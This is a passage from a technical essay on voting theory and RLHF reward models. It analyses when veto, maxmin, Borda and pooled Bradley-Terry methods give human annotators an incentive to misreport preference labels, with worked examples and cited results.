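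Exceptions exist in very small groups. With two voters, a dictatorship is a Condorcet rule, since an alternative can only beat the others by a majority if both voters rank it first. A less trivial exception exists with four voters and three alternatives. The rule eliminates every alternative that loses a majority vote to another, then elects the remaining alternative with the fewest last places, breaking ties in a fixed order. If a voter's last choice wins, it beats both of the others on the other three ballots, and checking the cases confirms that the voter could not have made it lose. If their second choice wins, any lie that might have elected their first choice might also have elected their last.

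### Why vetoes can work

Under the veto rule, Ruth vetoes the caveats, Omar vetoes the letter and Lena vetoes the blunt answer. Each response has one veto, so the caveats win on the tie-break. Ruth again gets her last choice, but this time she couldn't have avoided it by voting differently. If she had vetoed another response, the caveats would have had no vetoes and won outright.

Lena's second choice has won, as Ruth's did in the earlier veto example. Vetoing the caveats might have got Lena either the letter, her first choice, or the blunt answer, her last choice, so she has no regret either.

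The general argument takes few steps. Say that a voter's honest veto falls on $z$, their true last choice, and $w$ wins.

1. If $w$ is $z$, the voter has already done all they can against it. Moving the veto would make $z$ stronger.
2. If $w$ is something else, moving the veto can only help if it lands on $w$. Vetoing any other loser leaves $w$ as strong as before, and so can produce a new winner only by letting in $z$.
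3. Suppose that the other voters' vetoes cover every alternative except $w$ and $z$. The voter's honest veto then makes $w$ the only alternative without one, and $w$ wins.
4. If the voter vetoes $w$ instead, $z$ is the only alternative without a veto, and $z$ wins. The lie that might have helped could also have produced the worst result of all.

The third step requires the other $n-1$ voters' vetoes to cover $m-2$ alternatives, which is possible if $n$ is at least $m-1$. With fewer voters, the rule is no longer regret-free. Suppose Ruth and one colleague choose among all four answers, with ties broken in the order caveats, letter, blunt, refusal. Ruth ranks them blunt, letter, caveats, refusal. If she honestly vetoes the refusal, the caveats win unless her colleague vetoes them. But the refusal could not have won, because two vetoes leave at least two answers without a veto and the refusal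 loses every tie. When Ruth sees the caveats win, she knows that vetoing them would have given her the letter or the blunt answer.

### Maxmin and the odd condition on its numbers

The maxmin rule elects the alternative whose worst place on any ballot is highest. If 39 annotators rank the letter first and the blunt answer second, and one annotator ranks caveats first, the blunt answer second, the refusal third and the letter fourth, the blunt answer wins because its worst place is second, while the letter's is fourth.

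On the three ballots from Ruth, Omar and Lena, every response is last once, so all three tie and the caveats win. Ruth cannot change this, because Omar still ranks the letter last and Lena still ranks the blunt answer last. Under maxmin, no voter whose last choice wins can change the result, because every other alternative must be last on someone else's ballot and stays last there whatever this voter does.

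With a fixed tie-breaking order, the maxmin rule is regret-free if and only if $n$ is at least $m-1$, as with the veto rule, or $n$ divides $m-1$. The second case arises from how many alternatives a few voters can exclude between them.

An example with two annotators and four responses shows what goes wrong when neither condition holds. Ruth honestly ranks the blunt answer first, then the letter, the caveats and the refusal, and the caveats win. If her colleague had put the blunt answer or the letter in their top two, that response would have beaten the caveats, so the colleague's top two must be the caveats and the refusal. If Ruth had instead ranked the refusal third and the caveats last, the caveats would have dropped to fourth place. The refusal would have tied at third with whichever of the blunt answer and the letter her colleague ranked third, and would have lost the tie. Ruth can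 therefore work out that lying would have produced a winner she prefers to the caveats.

With five responses, two annotators' top threes must overlap, but they may share only one response. If Ruth pushes the winner out of her top three, she has to let in a response she likes less. That response may then be the only one in both top threes, in which case it wins without a tie-break. When $n$ divides $m-1$, the voters' rankings can always leave exactly one alternative in this way, so a lie that might help a voter can also give them a worse result.

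### Approval rules and who breaks the ties

Plurality and the veto rule are both forms of $k$-approval. Voters approve only their first choice under plurality, and everything but their last choice under the veto rule.

Rules between plurality and veto are regret-free only in special cases. Suppose an annotator disapproves of two or more responses and one of them wins. If there are enough voters, the winner may be the annotator's last choice and may have narrowly beaten another response they disapproved. The annotator could have elected that other response by approving it, with no risk of a worse result. This can't happen under the veto rule, because each voter disapproves of only one response.

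The problem disappears if there are so few voters that some response always has everyone's approval. Each voter disapproves of $m-k$ responses, so this holds if $n(m-k)$ is at most $m-1$. With a fixed tie-breaking order, however, Ruth's trick with the caveats and the refusal works again if $n(m-k)$ is less than $m-1$, so $n(m-k)$ must equal $m-1$. With nine responses, two annotators could approve five each, or four annotators could approve seven each.

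The tie-break matters throughout. A fixed order treats all voters alike but favours some alternatives. The other method, letting one designated voter's ranking settle ties, treats the alternatives alike but gives that voter extra power. It also keeps the other voters from knowing how ties will be settled, which is information a liar could use. Ruth could safely veto the caveats because she knew that the refusal would lose every tie. If her colleague's ranking settled ties, it might put the caveats first and the refusal second, and Ruth's lie would then elect the refusal.

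| Rule, with at least three voters or alternatives as needed | Regret-free with a fixed order for ties | Regret-free if a fixed voter settles ties |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | if $n \ge m-1$, or if $n$ divides $m-1$ | always |
| Veto | if $n \ge m-1$ | always |
| $k$-approval, with $k$ from 2 to $m-2$ | if $n(m-k) = m-1$ | if $n(m-k) \le m-1$ |
| Borda, plurality and Dowdall, more than two voters | never | never |
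| Condorcet rules that meet the monotonicity condition | not outside very small groups | not outside very small groups |

Developers could use the second method by having a senior annotator settle ties. With only two annotators and nine responses, at least seven responses receive no veto, so the senior annotator would nearly always get their first choice. A fixed tie-breaking order is easier to defend for a project that wants annotators to represent the public equally, and the developers could draw a new order at random for each prompt. The conditions in the table would apply directly only if the developers announced the order before the annotators voted.

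### How many annotators a project would need

With four responses, both rules need three annotators for every prompt if ties are broken in a fixed order. Three to five people judged each pair in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project, so a similar team would be large enough for four responses, and five people could handle six. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time. For nine, the veto rule needs eight annotators, while maxmin works with two, four, or eight or more.

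The gaps in that list make maxmin awkward to use. If a project assigns four annotators to nine responses and one annotator misses the deadline, the remaining three no longer meet the condition. Even with all four annotators, discarding one response as a duplicate breaks the condition, because 4 does not divide 7. Under the veto rule, adding annotators or removing a response never breaks the guarantee.

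The veto rule gives larger teams further protection. Ikeda proved that with a fixed order for ties, honesty is the best response in every worst case exactly when $n$ is at least $2m-1$. Four responses therefore require at least seven annotators, and nine require seventeen. With fewer annotators, some voters' last choice can never win if they veto it, and they may be able to escape the next-worst result by lying. For example, Lena's last choice, the blunt answer, comes last in the tie-break order and cannot win in a group of three if she vetoes it. The caveats are then the worst result she can get, and she can escape them by lying when both colleagues also veto the blunt answer. She has no regret only because she can't tell whether they did. When there are at least as many voters as alternatives, no other scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order passes Ikeda's test.

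### What annotators know about one another

The guarantee is for voters who know the winner and their own ballot, and a small change in this information can reverse the results. In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) considered a voter who knows, before voting, which alternative would win on everyone else's ballots. They remark that most rules, including plurality, are then immune to safe manipulation. This is consistent with plurality not being regret-free, because the voter in their model knows less. Someone who has voted for the blunt answer and seen the caveats win knows that the blunt answer was too far behind for one vote to elect it. Before voting, they wouldn't know this, and their honest vote might be the one that elects it.

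The model that fits annotation depends on where annotators get their information. An annotator who submits a ranking and then learns which response won is in the position Arribillaga and colleagues describe. A new recruit who knows only the existing team's preferences is closer to the other model, and has less reason to lie under the familiar rules.

Annotators may also know how particular colleagues vote, because they work side by side or discuss difficult prompts. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures a rule's resistance to manipulation by the smallest number of other voters' ballots that, if known, could make a lie safe. With $n$ voters and $m$ candidates, this number is about $n/m$ for the veto rule, which is close to the weakest of the scoring rules, and about $n/2$ for plurality, which is close to the strongest. In a team of 40 choosing among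 four responses, an annotator might need to know only 9 to 11 other ballots under the veto rule, but 21 under plurality.

A count of vetoes explains the difference. Suppose an annotator knows that 11 of the 40 will veto the refusal. At most 29 vetoes remain for the other three responses, so at least one of them will receive 9 or fewer, and the refusal cannot win. An annotator who likes the refusal least can therefore veto their second-worst response instead. This lie can't hurt them and may help. It requires little information about the other votes, since most people who use chatbots could guess that an unhelpful refusal will get many vetoes. The veto rule's good performance under regret-free truth-telling therefore depends on the assumption that an annotator learns the winner but has no idea which response is generally unpopular.

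Hartman and colleagues note that neither standard implies the other. Their measure also distinguishes between tops-only rules. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) proved that if a tops-only rule treats voters equally, follows unanimous votes and never drops a winner because it gained a supporter, safe manipulation never requires knowing more than half the ballots, rounded up. Under the rule that keeps a default unless everyone names the same alternative, knowing one ballot can be enough.

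Ruth's original plan depended on this kind of knowledge. In her group of five, she and one other annotator rank the responses blunt, letter, caveats, refusal. The other three rank the letter first and the blunt answer second. Under maxmin, the letter and the blunt answer tie, since neither falls below second place on any ballot. If the tie-break favours the letter, it wins. But Ruth can make the blunt answer win by submitting the false ranking blunt, caveats, refusal, letter, which lowers the letter's worst place to fourth. Under the veto rule, with the order letter, blunt, caveats, refusal, she can do the same by vetoing the letter.

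With four responses, five annotators are more than enough to make both rules regret-free. The guarantee holds because Ruth's lie could have gone wrong. If her four colleagues had all ranked the responses in the order caveats, letter, refusal, blunt, her honest ballot would have elected the letter under maxmin, and her false one would have elected the caveats. But Ruth has a fair idea of what her colleagues like and would consider that case far-fetched, so a regret-free rule would not stop her from lying.

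Conitzer, Walsh and Xia explored another possible defence, making safe lies hard to find. Under the Borda count, deciding whether a lie is safe is NP-hard, even when the voter is unsure of at most four pairwise comparisons on each of the other ballots. This means that no known method is fast in every large case. Under plurality and veto, a fast method exists. The difficulty under Borda would offer little protection in annotation, because a typical prompt has a handful of responses and a computer can check every possible ballot.

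### What the two rules give up

The veto rule ignores most of each annotator's ranking. On the honest ballots of Ruth's group of five, the refusal receives all five vetoes and the other three responses receive none. If the caveats come first in the tie-break order, they win, although all five annotators prefer both the letter and the blunt answer. Economists call a rule efficient if it never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another. The veto rule with a fixed order is not efficient, and adding annotators would not fix this, because a group of any size that agreed could get the same result.

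Corollary 3 of Arribillaga and colleagues' paper shows that with more than two voters, no efficient scoring rule that treats voters equally is regret-free. The paper's introduction extends this to all efficient rules that treat voters equally, but maxmin with a fixed order is a regret-free counterexample. It treats voters equally, and it is efficient because if everyone prefers the letter to the caveats, the caveats rank even lower than the letter on the ballot where the letter does worst.

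Maxmin has a different weakness, which grows with the number of annotators. When every response is last on at least one ballot, they all tie and the fixed order decides. If one annotator in twenty would rank the letter last, the chance that nobody does is 77% in a group of five, 13% in a group of 40, and about one in 28,000 in a group of 200. The other responses are presumably less popular and will be ranked last by someone sooner. In a large group, the rule would therefore return whatever the developers had put first in the order, almost regardless of the ballots, and annotators would have no reason to lie simply because their rankings would no longer matter.

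Mistakes would have the same effect as real dislike, since an annotator who reads a ranking scale upside down puts their favourite response last. One such ballot in 40 shifts the totals slightly under the Borda count, but it can stop the leading response from winning under maxmin. A group of three to eight annotators reduces this risk and is large enough for the guarantee with four responses. Maxmin therefore seems best suited to small panels that judge the same prompt, if it suits annotation at all.

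Both rules also produce only a single winner for each prompt, without scores, which is less than a reward model needs. Developers could turn the winner into preference labels by recording that it beat each of the other responses, which gives eight labels for nine responses. Full rankings from the eight annotators that the veto rule requires would give 288 pairwise labels, 36 from each annotator.

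Using the veto counts as scores would keep more information, but the theorem would no longer apply. An annotator might then care about the gap between two responses' scores as well as which response wins, and could widen that gap by moving a veto even when the winner stayed the same. These results also don't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that applies a similar principle to the reward scores of groups of people instead of to places on ballots.

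## Which voting rule a reward model applies

When developers pool many people's labels and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model in the usual way, they are applying the Borda count, though they may not think of this as choosing a voting rule. The Borda count can leave honest voters with regret. Real training differs in several ways from the conditions under which the reward model matches the Borda count, and some of these differences change an annotator's reasons to be honest.

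### A single pair gives no reason to lie

Suppose Ruth and her four colleagues compare only the letter and the blunt answer, and the developers keep whichever gets more votes. Ruth prefers the blunt answer. A false vote from her could make the blunt answer lose but never make it win, so majority voting on a single pair is strategy-proof.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to this pair alone also gives annotators a reason to label honestly. If $k$ of $n$ annotators choose the blunt answer, the best-fitting difference between its score and the other answer's is $\ln\frac{k}{n-k}$. This difference rises with $k$, so Ruth's honest label always moves the scores in the direction she wants.

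A labeller gains an incentive to lie when the reward model is fitted to other pairs as well. In her original plan, Ruth compared the letter with the blunt answer honestly but lied about how the letter compares with the caveats and the refusal. Those two lies affect how the letter ranks against the blunt answer because the letter has only one score, which has to fit all its comparisons at once.

### Why pooled labels produce the Borda count

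Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, their term for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. An important case is the annotator's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled labels from people with different preferences ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons each response wins.

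Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof:

1. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to a single score reduces the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

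2. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the number $y$ actually has, both per annotator. The best-fitting scores make the two equal for every response.
3. Add ½ to each side, as if $y$ also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t-r(z))$ is the same function for every response.
4. Since $f$ rises with $t$, a response with more wins must have a higher score.

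Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

After Ruth's two false labels, the letter has 11 wins, the blunt answer 12, the caveats 6 and the refusal 1. With the caveats' score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are about 1.75 for the blunt answer, 1.45 for the letter and −1.84 for the refusal. Under the model, the letter now has a 43% chance of beating the blunt answer, although three of the five labels on that pair still favour the letter.

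The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The developers compare all pairs equally often. Otherwise $f$ would differ from one response to another.
- The reward function can give each response any score, independently of the others. If changing one score also moved others, the equation in the first step might not hold.
- The data are unlimited, so that the shares in the labels match those in the population. If each annotator labels every pair, as Ruth's group does, the theorem holds exactly for that group, however small it is.
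- A best fit exists. With honest labels from Ruth's group, it doesn't, because the refusal never wins and the fit keeps improving as its score falls. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty for large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the result on artificial data, where the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued a number below 0.8 at exactly that number. For numbers from 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss set the value to either twice the number or zero. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and diverged from the average values.

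### A top-scoring response can leave annotators with regret

A system that returns the highest-scoring response from such a model elects the Borda winner. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that the Borda count is not regret-free when there are more than two voters and at least three alternatives, so the system is not regret-free when there are more than two annotators and at least three responses.

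In the group of Ruth, Omar and Lena, Ruth turns a three-way tie into scores of about 0.47 for the letter, 0 for the caveats and −0.47 for the blunt answer by swapping her top two choices. She avoids her last choice without risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already warned that annotators may have an incentive to misreport, a well-known problem with the Borda count. The regret result is stronger because Ruth needs to know only which response won.

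Developers can't fix this by applying the maxmin or veto rule to the same pooled labels. The table shows two pairs of annotators, with each ranking listed from best to worst.

| | One annotator | The other annotator | Winner under maxmin and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | letter, blunt, caveats | caveats, blunt, letter | blunt |
| Second pair | blunt, letter, caveats | caveats, letter, blunt | letter |

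In both cases, the annotators disagree about every pair of responses, so the pooled labels are identical. No method that sees only those labels can tell that the winner should differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues used rankings like these to prove that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that can be worked out from pairwise shares. The same example rules out maxmin as this report defines it. (They show that a rule called "maximin" can be worked out from such shares, but it looks at a response's worst head-to-head result, not its worst place on a ballot.)

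Changing the loss function doesn't help either. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that different losses correspond to different voting rules, but a loss that uses only pooled comparisons faces the same limit. To use maxmin or veto, developers would have to keep each annotator's ranking intact. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a training process that would allow this, in which a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the developers fit the reward model to the combined ranking.

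### When some responses come up more often than others

Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, so common kinds of answer turn up in more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted reward model then ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, in which wins against common responses count for more.

The weights can change the winner. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C beat B under the Borda count by 25 points to 24. If the developers sampled C twice as often as A or B, B would come first, because most voters prefer B to C and comparisons between the two would count for more.

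Adding a near-copy of C would have the same effect. Suppose voters treat the copy just like C and split evenly when comparing the two. B then has 37 wins and C has 36½. Conitzer and colleagues warn that chatbot responses are often similar and that the Borda count handles such clones badly. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours.

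This sensitivity mostly gives power to whoever generates the responses, which annotators rarely do, but it can matter a great deal to users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that for some ways of sampling pairs, there is no limit to how far RLHF can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction.

### When one annotator labels each pair, or a majority decides

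The Borda count can fail to pick a response that a majority prefers to every other. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of annotators value *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value *b* at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values *c* at 2. A majority prefers *a* to *b* and to *c*, and *a* has the highest average value. But for every 100 annotators, *b* wins 130 comparisons and *a* only 120, so the fitted model ranks *b* first. Supporters of *a* can correct this by lying. If slightly more than one in six of them labelled *c* better than *b*, *a* would come first.

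Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice if it can overrule majorities like this. They answered that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair. With one label per pair, a response's share of wins against any rival is either 0 or 1. A response that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

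However, this result assumes that only one person labels each pair, so the "majority" is that person's preference. If a random member of Ruth's group compares the letter with the blunt answer, there is a 40% chance that the label will favour the blunt answer. The theorem guarantees only that the model agrees with that label, not that it reflects what most people want. The assumption also doesn't always hold, since three to five people judged each pair for HelpSteer3.

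When several people label the same pair of responses, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with a single one for the majority's choice. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already do this.

Ruth's original plan would fail under majority labels. The letter beats the blunt answer three votes to two, and even after her lies it would beat the caveats and the refusal four to one. But the Copeland rule is a Condorcet rule, so Ruth's swap in the group with Omar and Lena still works. Majority labels therefore keep some lies from working but don't meet the standard.

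### When responses share features

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which each response has a list of known features and its score is a weighted sum of them. This describes a reward model that keeps a language model's internal representation fixed and trains only a final layer.

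When its scores are restricted, the Bradley-Terry model can provably rank one response above another even if every annotator prefers the other. This can happen even when all pairs are compared equally often, and the result holds for a broad class of convex loss functions. It cannot happen with unrestricted scores, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count.

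The proof begins with three responses and two features, which we can call detail and politeness. Response *a* has two units of detail and one of politeness, *b* has one of each, and *c* has none of either. Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c*. The other 40% dislike it and rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Everyone likes politeness, but the 40% care more about avoiding detail.

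Moving from *c* to *b* adds detail and politeness, while moving from *b* to *a* adds only detail. Annotators split 60 to 40 on both changes, so the best-fitting model gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and politeness a weight of zero.

Suppose we now add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of *c* slightly more polite and slightly less detailed than *c*. If these differences are the right size, everyone prefers the copy to *c*, but the model gives the copy a lower score because it is less detailed. The unanimous labels have little effect on the fit because the two responses are so similar. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer kinds of reward model.

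Such a model no longer follows the Borda count, so the proof that the Borda count causes regret doesn't establish whether the model does. Ge and colleagues designed an alternative that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majority rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model.

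If the features allow every ranking of three responses, no method that respects consistent majority rankings can be regret-free. The reason is the same as for Condorcet rules. Once Ruth, Omar or Lena swaps their top two responses to avoid their last choice, the majorities form a consistent ranking, which the method must follow. A method can therefore be fairer to majorities without being any safer from dishonest labels.

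If annotators' preferences are themselves weighted sums of features, some rankings may never occur, so more methods could be strategy-proof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes this point for a similar linear setting, with random dictatorship as its main example.

### How labels differ from ballots

In an election, every voter can rank a fixed list of candidates, but annotators see only a few samples from an endless supply of prompts and responses. Developers also want a function that can score responses nobody has judged. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) concludes from these differences that strategy-proofness is "a less pressing concern" for reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues, by contrast, call the incentive to misreport a key implication of their theorem. The differences give reasons for both more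 and less concern about strategy-proofness.

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement among annotators as noise in their estimates of one true score, whereas a ballot records a voter's own ranking. Micha (2025), in a summary also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that people may disagree because they have different values. Annotators have a motive to lie only if the model's assumption is wrong, because if all disagreement were noise, they would want the same response to win.

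Treating labels as noisy also gives liars more freedom. A ballot has to be a consistent ranking, so Ruth can't put the letter below the refusal without misreporting at least one other pair. With separate labels, she can label the refusal as better than the letter and answer honestly about every other pair. Her labels then form a cycle, but honest annotators who make mistakes also produce cycles. This one lie lowers the letter's total from 13 to 12, which ties it with the blunt answer.

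**Few pairs per annotator.** Ruth can lie only about the pairs she receives, and she may never learn how her colleagues labelled the others, which makes a plan such as hers harder to carry out. But if she is the only person to label a pair, nobody outvotes her. Suppose each of the six pairs is labelled by only one person, and a colleague has chosen the letter over the blunt answer. If the remaining labels are honest, the letter wins all three of its comparisons and comes first. If Ruth falsely labels the caveats as better than the letter, the letter, the blunt answer and the caveats tie with two wins each. The results about regret-free rules assume complete rankings, so they don't directly cover annotators who each label a few pairs.

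With a fixed tie-breaking order, the number of annotators must be at least the number of responses minus one for the veto rule to be regret-free. No project could meet this condition for every response a chatbot might write, so the guarantee can cover only the small sets that annotators rank. Dai and Fleisig argue that strategic behaviour is less of a worry when there are very many alternatives, but they don't prove it. In a footnote, they cite work on classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the learned model substantially. But an annotator with little influence may still do slightly better by lying.

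Adding responses can even let a dishonest labeler distort the scores more. Moving the letter from second place to last lowers its Borda score by two points when Ruth ranks four responses, and by seven when she ranks nine.

Dai and Fleisig treat each combination of a prompt and a response as a separate alternative, because the reward model has to score them all. A label about the deposit question can therefore change the scores of answers about medicine or cooking. This weakens the protection against dishonest labels that a single pair offers. Ruth might prefer a gentle answer to a question about bereavement but label a curt one as better, hoping to make the model more direct on other questions.

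Such effects also make lying riskier. When Ruth labels the refusal better than the letter, she may teach the model to refuse other requests, which she would dislike. Under the definition of regret-free truth-telling, even an unlikely harm of this kind can be enough to keep her from regretting an honest label. Shared parameters might therefore help a reward model meet the definition, but only because annotators can't predict what their lies will do.

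A reward model produces scores instead of picking a winner, and developers train the policy on those scores, so annotators may care about the gaps between scores as well as their order. Conitzer and colleagues show how this can encourage people to exaggerate when they rate responses from 0 to 10. Suppose an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the evaluator wants. If the developers used the median, the result would be 6 with either rating.

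Annotators can also learn more from the scores than which response won. In Ruth's group, the fitted scores imply that the letter wins about 2.2 of its three comparisons per annotator, or 11 wins among five people. Anyone who knows the scores and the size of the group can calculate every response's total in the same way. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that voters who know the totals can sometimes manipulate even the veto rule safely. A large neural network fits its labels less exactly, so its scores would give only a rough estimate of the totals. Still, developers who let annotators query the reward model give them information that the regret-free guarantee assumes they don't have.

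## When a false label pays under the trained model

The Borda result describes a reward model's scores, but users see responses from the policy, which uses those scores to choose text partly at random. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this partly random step can remove the incentive to lie. If annotators label without noise, their utilities are linear in known features, and users bring the same mix of queries that annotators labelled, ordinary pooled reward learning converges to a strategy-proof rule. This doesn't contradict the Borda theorem, since both results follow from the same equation. Whether Ruth gains from a false label depends on how the developers use the scores, and mostly on how strongly they train the policy to maximise them.

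### Measuring what a model gives each annotator

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the use of a model as a series of queries, each with two responses from which the model picks one. As in the linear setting of Ge and colleagues, a response's value is a weighted sum of its features, but here each annotator $n$ has their own weights, $\theta_n$. For a query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the first response's features minus the second's. Then $\alpha_z^\top\theta_n$ is how much more annotator $n$ values the first response. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first response with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$.

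The model's impact vector compares these choices with a coin toss:

$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big], \qquad U_n(\theta)=\theta_n^\top\psi(\theta)$$

The impact has one entry per feature, which measures how much more of that feature users get than they would if coin flips decided every query. An annotator's utility $U_n$, also measured relative to coin flips, is the impact weighted by that annotator's preferences.

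Suppose half of all queries offer a choice between two responses that differ by one unit of detail, and the other half between two that differ by one unit of politeness. A model picks the more detailed response 80% of the time and the more polite one 60% of the time. Its impact is 0.15 for detail (half of 0.3) and 0.05 for politeness (half of 0.1). An annotator who values a unit of politeness at 2 and a unit of detail at −1 gets $0.10-0.15=-0.05$, so this person would have done slightly better with the coin.

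The possible impacts form a convex set with the coin toss at its centre, so for any two possible models, there is a model whose impact equals the average of theirs or comes as close to it as one likes. Averaging the two models' parameters would generally give a model with a different impact.

### Why each label counts separately

The proof of the Borda theorem begins with the fact that, at the best-fitting scores, the wins the model predicts for each response equal the wins it actually has. When scores depend on features, the same condition holds feature by feature. If $\mu_z$ is the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first response, the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy

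$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z-\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\hat\theta)\big)\alpha_z\Big]=0$$

If users' queries have the same mix as the training queries, the label shares can replace the model's probabilities in the formula for its impact. An annotator's utility is then

$$U_n(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z-\tfrac12\big)\,\alpha_z^\top\theta_n\Big]$$

This is a sum with one term per query, and each term is linear in that query's label share. When Ruth labels a pair falsely, she lowers that pair's term and leaves the others unchanged. The false label also changes the model's results on other pairs, which her original plan relied on. But once the gains and losses on those pairs are included, her total loss over all queries exactly equals the drop in the falsely labeled pair's term. This holds for any set of false labels, including inconsistent ones that no ranking could produce.

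Pooled reward learning is one of a family of methods that the paper calls voting by issues. Annotators vote on every query, and a separate rule for each query turns the votes into a probability of picking the first response. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely to be picked, and a response that gets every vote must be picked with certainty. Every such method is strategy-proof in this setting, because an honest vote is the annotator's best vote on each query and doesn't affect any other query. The rule could be a majority vote, but pooled learning with noise-free labels uses the share of annotators who prefer each response, so a response that 60% prefer gets a probability of 60%. The fitted model may not match that share on every query, but it matches the total impact, which is all that matters to annotators with linear utilities.

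If annotators' labels are noisy, as in the Bradley-Terry model, they sometimes choose the response they like less, especially when the two are close. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator then gains by labelling as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and gains more the more they exaggerate, so strategy-proofness formally fails. However, an annotator who exaggerates without limit always chooses the response they prefer, so none of their labels is a misreport in the ordinary sense. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define misreporting as a change in an annotator's label probabilities, because a definition based on single labels would confuse manipulation with annotators correcting their own mistakes. On either definition, the incentive here is to label more carefully.

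The paper also bounds how far noise can move the result. Let $\lambda_n$ be annotator $n$'s share of the labels on every query, $\psi_n^*$ the impact that $n$ would choose, $\eta$ the precision of the labels, $A$ the average length of $\alpha_z$, and $m_n$ the smallest difference in utility that $n$ faces on any query. Then

$$\Big\|\psi(\hat\theta)-\sum_n\lambda_n\psi_n^*\Big\|\;\le\; A\sum_n\lambda_n e^{-\eta m_n}$$

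If every annotator picks their preferred response 99.3% of the time even on their closest call, the right side is below 1% of $A$. If the closest call is nearly a toss-up, the right side approaches $A$, and the bound guarantees nothing, since no two possible impacts differ by more than $A$. Any large set of prompts will contain near toss-ups, so the bound is of little use for real data. The actual deviation may be much smaller, because annotators lose little from mistakes on close calls. People do make such mistakes. In one dataset the paper uses, about who should get a kidney, participants changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated comparisons.

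### Random dictatorship and what it costs

When each annotator supplies the same share of the labels on every query, the noise-free limit is a random dictatorship. Developers could implement it by training a separate model for each annotator and drawing one at random for each query, but they don't have to. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every annotator the same expected utility as this lottery, or come arbitrarily close, because averages of possible impacts are also possible. Annotators needn't know their chances of being drawn, but developers must fix those chances before seeing any labels.

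In 1977 Gibbard extended the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to voting rules that use lotteries. As *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains, every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that look at only one voter's ballot and rules under which only two alternatives can ever win. If the rule must also never elect an alternative when everyone prefers another, only random dictatorships remain. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) objects that random dictatorships miss good compromises. However, Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply here because linear utilities rule out some preferences. Majority voting on each query can also be strategy-proof in this setting, and nobody has a complete list of the rules that are.

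A random dictatorship also ignores how much people care. Suppose nine annotators each value a short answer at 1 more than a long one, while a tenth, who needs the detail, values the long answer at 10 more. The long answer is better by 1 in total, so always giving it beats a coin toss by 0.5. A random dictatorship gives it only a tenth of the time, which is worse than the coin toss by 0.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, unless the measure of total welfare counts only one person, any random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total, depending on people's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a related limit for strategy-proof training methods in general.

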